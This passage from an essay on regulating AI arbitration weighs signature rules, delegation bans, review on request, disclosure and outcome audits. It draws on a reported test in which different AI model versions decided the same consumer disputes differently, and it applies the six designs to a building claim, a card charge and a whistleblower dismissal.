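Arbitrators have more control than those operators had, and one who signs without reading deserves the blame. But the provider chooses the tool, the fee and the deadline. A law that makes the arbitrator accountable should give the provider matching duties, such as allowing enough paid time to read the file.

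### The claim to be judged by a person

Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, argued in May that a court's final decision is a person's last chance to assert their rights. He said that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after legislation (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Evans makes a related argument from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that due process requires a meaningful opportunity to be heard. He writes that "there is no hearer present" when a machine decides.

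Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tested four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and wider effects on society. He found that none supports a general right, and proposed instead a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. He also does not think that a human decision-maker always protects dignity. An overworked official may be a powerful stranger who dislikes the person and judges them hastily, and a machine's impersonality may be easier to bear. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, largely agrees, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better.

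Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version of the right, Article 22 of the GDPR, has failed in all its aims, including accuracy and dignity. He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the automated decision as well as within it. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to comparing AI with flawed humans because the comparison leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

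The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgments, and he was writing about governments, which people cannot opt out of. Whether a manager dismissed someone in bad faith is a moral question, while whether a company paid an invoice usually isn't, so the claim to a human ruling is much stronger in a dismissal case than in a debt dispute.

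Vos distinguishes cases by whether the parties consented. In a June speech on arbitration, also published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), he said he was not unduly worried about awards made entirely by machines, because the parties would have chosen the process. He expected some to choose it simply because it was the cheapest.

### People who never chose arbitration

That answer holds only if the parties have a real choice. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites research that found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies, and an estimate that such clauses cover 60 million non-union workers. He expects companies to use the same contracts to introduce AI decisions, starting with simple, frequent disputes such as debt collection.

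Imre Szalai defends AI arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), but argues in *Stranger Disputes* (2025) that AI arbitrators are not appropriate for consumer and workplace disputes. Evans would also keep AI out of some employment cases.

Choosing the AI model gives companies a new way to influence results. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by three people from the dispute resolution platform Kleros, describes a test in which AI models received the same files and instructions for 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange.

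| Model | Wins for the customer | Wins for the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two versions of Claude disagreed in 11 cases, and in ten of those the newer version switched from the customer to the company. If an update were equally likely to move a case either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 1% of the time. One customer disputed a card charge of about $60, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version concluded there was a strong case of fraud, while the newer one concluded that the customer had not met the burden of proof.

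The experiment does not show which answers were right, and Kleros sells a competing service that uses human jurors. But a company that knew these figures would have an obvious reason to name a particular model in its contract.

A human arbitrator would not necessarily correct this. Horton cites a study of human arbitrators in which an employee's chance of winning fell with each case the employer had previously arbitrated. An arbitrator who signs whatever the model drafts would also pass on the model's tendencies. Consumers need some control over which tool the company uses, or a way out of the process, at least as much as they need a human signature.

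### Enforcement abroad and the missing appeal

Other countries may also refuse to recognise awards produced with AI. The New York Convention has no clear framework for AI that generates the substance of an award, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*. Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, warns that an award may fail if the arbitrator used AI for tasks relevant to the decision without every party's explicit consent. Kessler, in *Can AI be an arbitrator?*, thinks the English Arbitration Act probably wouldn't recognise an AI arbitrator's decision, though English law might recognise an AI award made under foreign law.

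A company whose opponent keeps its money abroad should therefore insist on a human who does the work of judging the case. The need to enforce abroad is a weaker reason for a law that covers every dispute, because most small building claims are domestic and commercial parties can judge for themselves where they might need to enforce.

The lack of an appeal is a better reason to require a human, but a legislature could also address that by letting AI rule first and adding a later check. Smiley and Rogers suggest that AI rulings could work like the dispute boards on large construction projects, which give quick, provisional rulings so that work can continue. A party that disagrees can still take the dispute to full arbitration. This would save money as long as most losing parties accepted the provisional ruling.

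### Freedom of contract and the price of a human

Horton opposes a national ban on automated arbitration partly because he sees no clear reason to stop two equally powerful companies from choosing it. Kessler notes that some litigants might accept a higher risk of error for a faster, cheaper process.

Evans replies that companies can still agree by contract to be bound by a machine's ruling. That is fair in principle, but suing for breach of contract over $20,000 could easily cost more than the companies saved by using AI.

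The cost of human review matters most in small claims. At $500 an hour, the three-hour review of a small file costs $1,500. That is 7.5% of a $20,000 claim, 46% of the $3,267 that John LaPaglia said he had overpaid on Steam, and 25 times the disputed $60 card charge.

The numbers are far larger in mass arbitration, in which lawyers file thousands of similar individual claims and the company owes a fee on each. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement after facing more than 75,000 demands, according to an article that Horton cites. Under a fee schedule the AAA adopted in 2021, that many claims would cost a company $6 million. Reviewing each claim for three hours would take 225,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. Horton thinks AI might decide such claims on their merits, so that neither side wins just because of the fees. Arbitrators could also decide a sample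 of near-identical claims, but then most claimants would not get an individual human decision either.

Making arbitration cheaper may not lead more people to use it. Horton cites a survey in which employment lawyers accepted 19% of potential clients who were free to go to court but only 11% of those who had to arbitrate. He expects that the prospect of a robot arbitrator would make lawyers even more reluctant to take clients who must arbitrate.

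### False assurance

Requiring human review can also make awards worse, if the reviewer spoils more drafts than they correct. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it is contradictory for institutions to adopt software because it outperforms people at a task and then ask people to check its work.

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad recommendations, and when they override the software, they often make the result worse. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. Green thinks oversight policies give "a false sense of security" because they make a faulty tool look safe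 enough to use.

Rules requiring human review also let an agency praise its software as better than people and then, when something goes wrong, blame the person who was supposed to check it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology companies blamed the people who had used the system. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

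Review procedures can discourage people from disagreeing with AI. Nevada planned to use an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would sign the draft if they agreed with it; otherwise, they would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The investigation could help improve the tool, but a busy referee would quickly learn that agreeing was less trouble. Vos, quoted in Legal Futures' *Vos*, similarly predicted that a judge with 1,000 machine decisions to check would end up approving them.

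Horton and Green disagree about what limit the law should set. Horton would borrow the test from *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case, and let arbitrators use AI as long as they don't treat its output as conclusive. Green thinks the reasoning in *Loomis* is contradictory, because the court praised risk scores for improving decisions but upheld the sentence on the ground that it would have been the same without the score. An arbitrator faces the same problem, since an AI draft can improve the outcome only by sometimes changing the arbitrator's mind.

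Much of Green's evidence comes from officials who see a risk score and can't easily check it, but an arbitrator can compare a draft with the exhibits. The law students who checked debt claims caught most of their AI tool's mistakes. Green doesn't want to remove people, and he notes that asking them for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can improve results. He mainly proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before it starts. In arbitration, this would require a provider to prove that its human reviewers improve its awards.

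### Six ways to write the rule

The table compares six rules that a legislature could adopt.

| Design | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule: a person must sign every award | Rulings by AI alone | Drafts signed unread | Close to nothing beyond the arbitrator's fee | Easy: courts refuse to confirm an unsigned ruling |
| Ban on delegation | Reliance that the arbitrator admits or that leaves obvious traces, such as invented cases | Hidden reliance on a draft with accurate citations | Little time, but uncertainty may deter useful tools | Hard: the loser must prove what the arbitrator did |
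| Prescribed review: read the record, note a view, check the draft, keep a log | Skipped steps and probably more omissions | Going through the motions, or using a private chatbot | About $1,500 for a small file and $3,500 for a larger one | Moderate: the log shows whether the steps took place |
| Human review on request | Errors that a party notices | Errors nobody recognises, and people who don't ask | Paid only in disputed cases | Easy to check that a review happened, hard to check its quality |
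| Disclosure with consent | AI use that a party would have refused | Every mistake in the award itself | A notice and a signed agreement | Easy if the AI use comes to light |
| Audits of outcomes | Bias, changes between model versions and habitual rubber-stamping | Most individual wrong awards | Fixed cost, spread over all cases | A regulator can require publication or suspend the tool |

A signature rule has the weakest effect on quality, but it is the easiest to adopt. Some states already have something close to it. Horton reports that about 20 have enacted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, a model statute that defines an arbitrator as "an individual appointed to render an award". He thinks those states would have to change their laws before they could allow AI arbitrators.

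A ban on delegation, like the one in California's SB 574, is right in principle, but a breach is hard to prove. A prescribed review process gives the court something to inspect. It could be limited to cases in which AI has analysed the merits or drafted the award, though it would still be expensive.

Review on request costs much less. If one loser in five asked for a $1,500 review, the average cost would be $300 a case. Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules on how institutions design and manage their systems. The EU's new rule for consumer disputes creates a version of this right.

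Of the designs listed, only audits would have detected the change between the two versions of Claude, because nobody could see it from one award. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 cases a year and pays independent arbitrators $1,500 each to decide 100 of them afresh. The audit would cost $150,000, or $150 for each case handled. If the auditors disagreed with 10% of the awards, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the audit would miss small changes in quality. Comparing win rates across all 1,000 cases would cost almost nothing and could show whether an update had favoured one side.

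These designs can work together, and the cheap ones address different failures. Audits find patterns across awards but don't help a person who received a wrong one. Review on request does help that person, though it reveals little about the system.

### Conditions for allowing awards by AI alone

Evans thinks that if society wants enforceable awards by AI alone, Congress should authorise them by statute. He proposes that such a law cover six matters:

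- **Informed consent.** Parties must specifically agree to a decision by a computer program, and a standard clause is not enough.
- **Explainability.** The system must give reasons that the parties and a court can follow.
- **Bias.** Someone must audit the training data, test the system and monitor its results.
- **Accountability.** The law must allocate responsibility among developers, institutions and the parties that use the system.
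- **Judicial review.** Courts need new grounds for cancelling an award, such as malfunction or systematic bias, and the power to examine how the system works.
- **Excluded disputes.** Congress might reserve some cases for humans, such as employment discrimination and civil rights claims.

The consent rule would do the most good because it would stop companies from imposing AI awards through standard contracts. Allocating responsibility also addresses Elish's concern better than a signature does.

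Explainability is of limited use, since both versions of Claude could explain their opposite rulings on the $60 charge. The new grounds for review would also let a party have an award cancelled if it lost because a machine systematically misread a type of contract, but not if it lost because a human arbitrator made the same mistake in every case. Congress might accept this inconsistency because a fault in one tool can affect thousands of people, but the same argument would support closer review of human arbitrators who decide thousands of cases.

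*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article on international arbitration, makes a more cautious proposal. In ordinary cases, human arbitrators would remain fully responsible for the facts, the legal reasoning and the signed award, but could use AI under strict disclosure rules. AI would decide alone only in small pilot schemes for simple, low-value, high-volume disputes, and only with the parties' explicit consent. Nobody could change the system's configuration during the pilot, so an update could not change who wins.

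States may act before Congress does. Horton told Bloomberg Government he could imagine a state forbidding fully automated arbitration, or allowing it only under fairness or transparency rules.

### Three disputes

Suppose a builder claims $20,000 from a property company, and both firms have agreed in writing to use AI. A bank customer disputes a $400 card charge under standard terms that require AI arbitration. A nurse says a manager dismissed them for reporting a safety problem. The manager says they made the decision a week before the report, and no document shows who is telling the truth.

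| Design | $20,000 building claim | $400 card charge | Nurse's dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | Makes the award easier to enforce | Almost no protection, since one person could sign hundreds a day | Almost no protection if the signer did not hear the witnesses |
| Ban on delegation | May block a process both firms want | Right in principle, but the customer can't prove a breach | Strong fit, because deciding whom to believe is plainly part of the decision |
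| Prescribed review | Costs 7.5% of the claim | Costs nearly four times the claim | Adds little to a hearing the arbitrator must run anyway |
| Review on request | Strong fit, because both sides know the file | Useful if the bank pays and asking is easy | Weak, because the reviewer would have to hear the witnesses again |
| Disclosure with consent | Probably enough, with a human signature | Consent is nominal | Consent is nominal |
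| Audits of outcomes | Help the firms choose a tool | Reveal whether the tool favours banks | May reveal a tendency to favour employers, but not who lied |

In the building claim, the law should protect the firms' choice. Disclosure, real consent and a human signature would give them an enforceable award, and they could agree to a fuller review if either wanted one. A legislature could also let them choose a decision by AI alone, on conditions like Evans's. Their contract should name the model version, because an update could otherwise change the decision-maker after they had agreed to it. It should also specify whether either side can request human review of the decision.

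The bank customer needs more protection, but providing it doesn't require three hours of an arbitrator's time. If the customer asks, the bank should pay for a short human review before the ruling becomes binding, and the provider should publish results by model version. If the bank won't accept those terms, the customer should be able to go to a small claims court. A rule that required only a human signature would add little protection.

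The argument for a human arbitrator is strongest in the nurse's case. In late 2025, three Winston & Strawn lawyers wrote in Er and colleagues that AI could not reliably assess credibility. Models have improved since then, and people are also poor at detecting lies, so accuracy alone doesn't settle whether a human should decide. But the nurse's lawyer can question the manager in front of an arbitrator, who can also ask questions and see how the manager responds when confronted with the dates. An arbitrator who only reads a draft afterwards can't do that. The law should therefore require the person who decides the case to hear the witnesses and record a view of their evidence before seeing any AI analysis.

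A state that imposed this rule on arbitrators would risk a challenge under the Federal Arbitration Act, although the rule would add little burden in a case that already needs a hearing. Congress could impose it without that risk. It has already treated one kind of dispute differently because of what is at stake for the people involved, when it amended the Act in 2022 to invalidate mandatory arbitration clauses in cases related to sexual misconduct.
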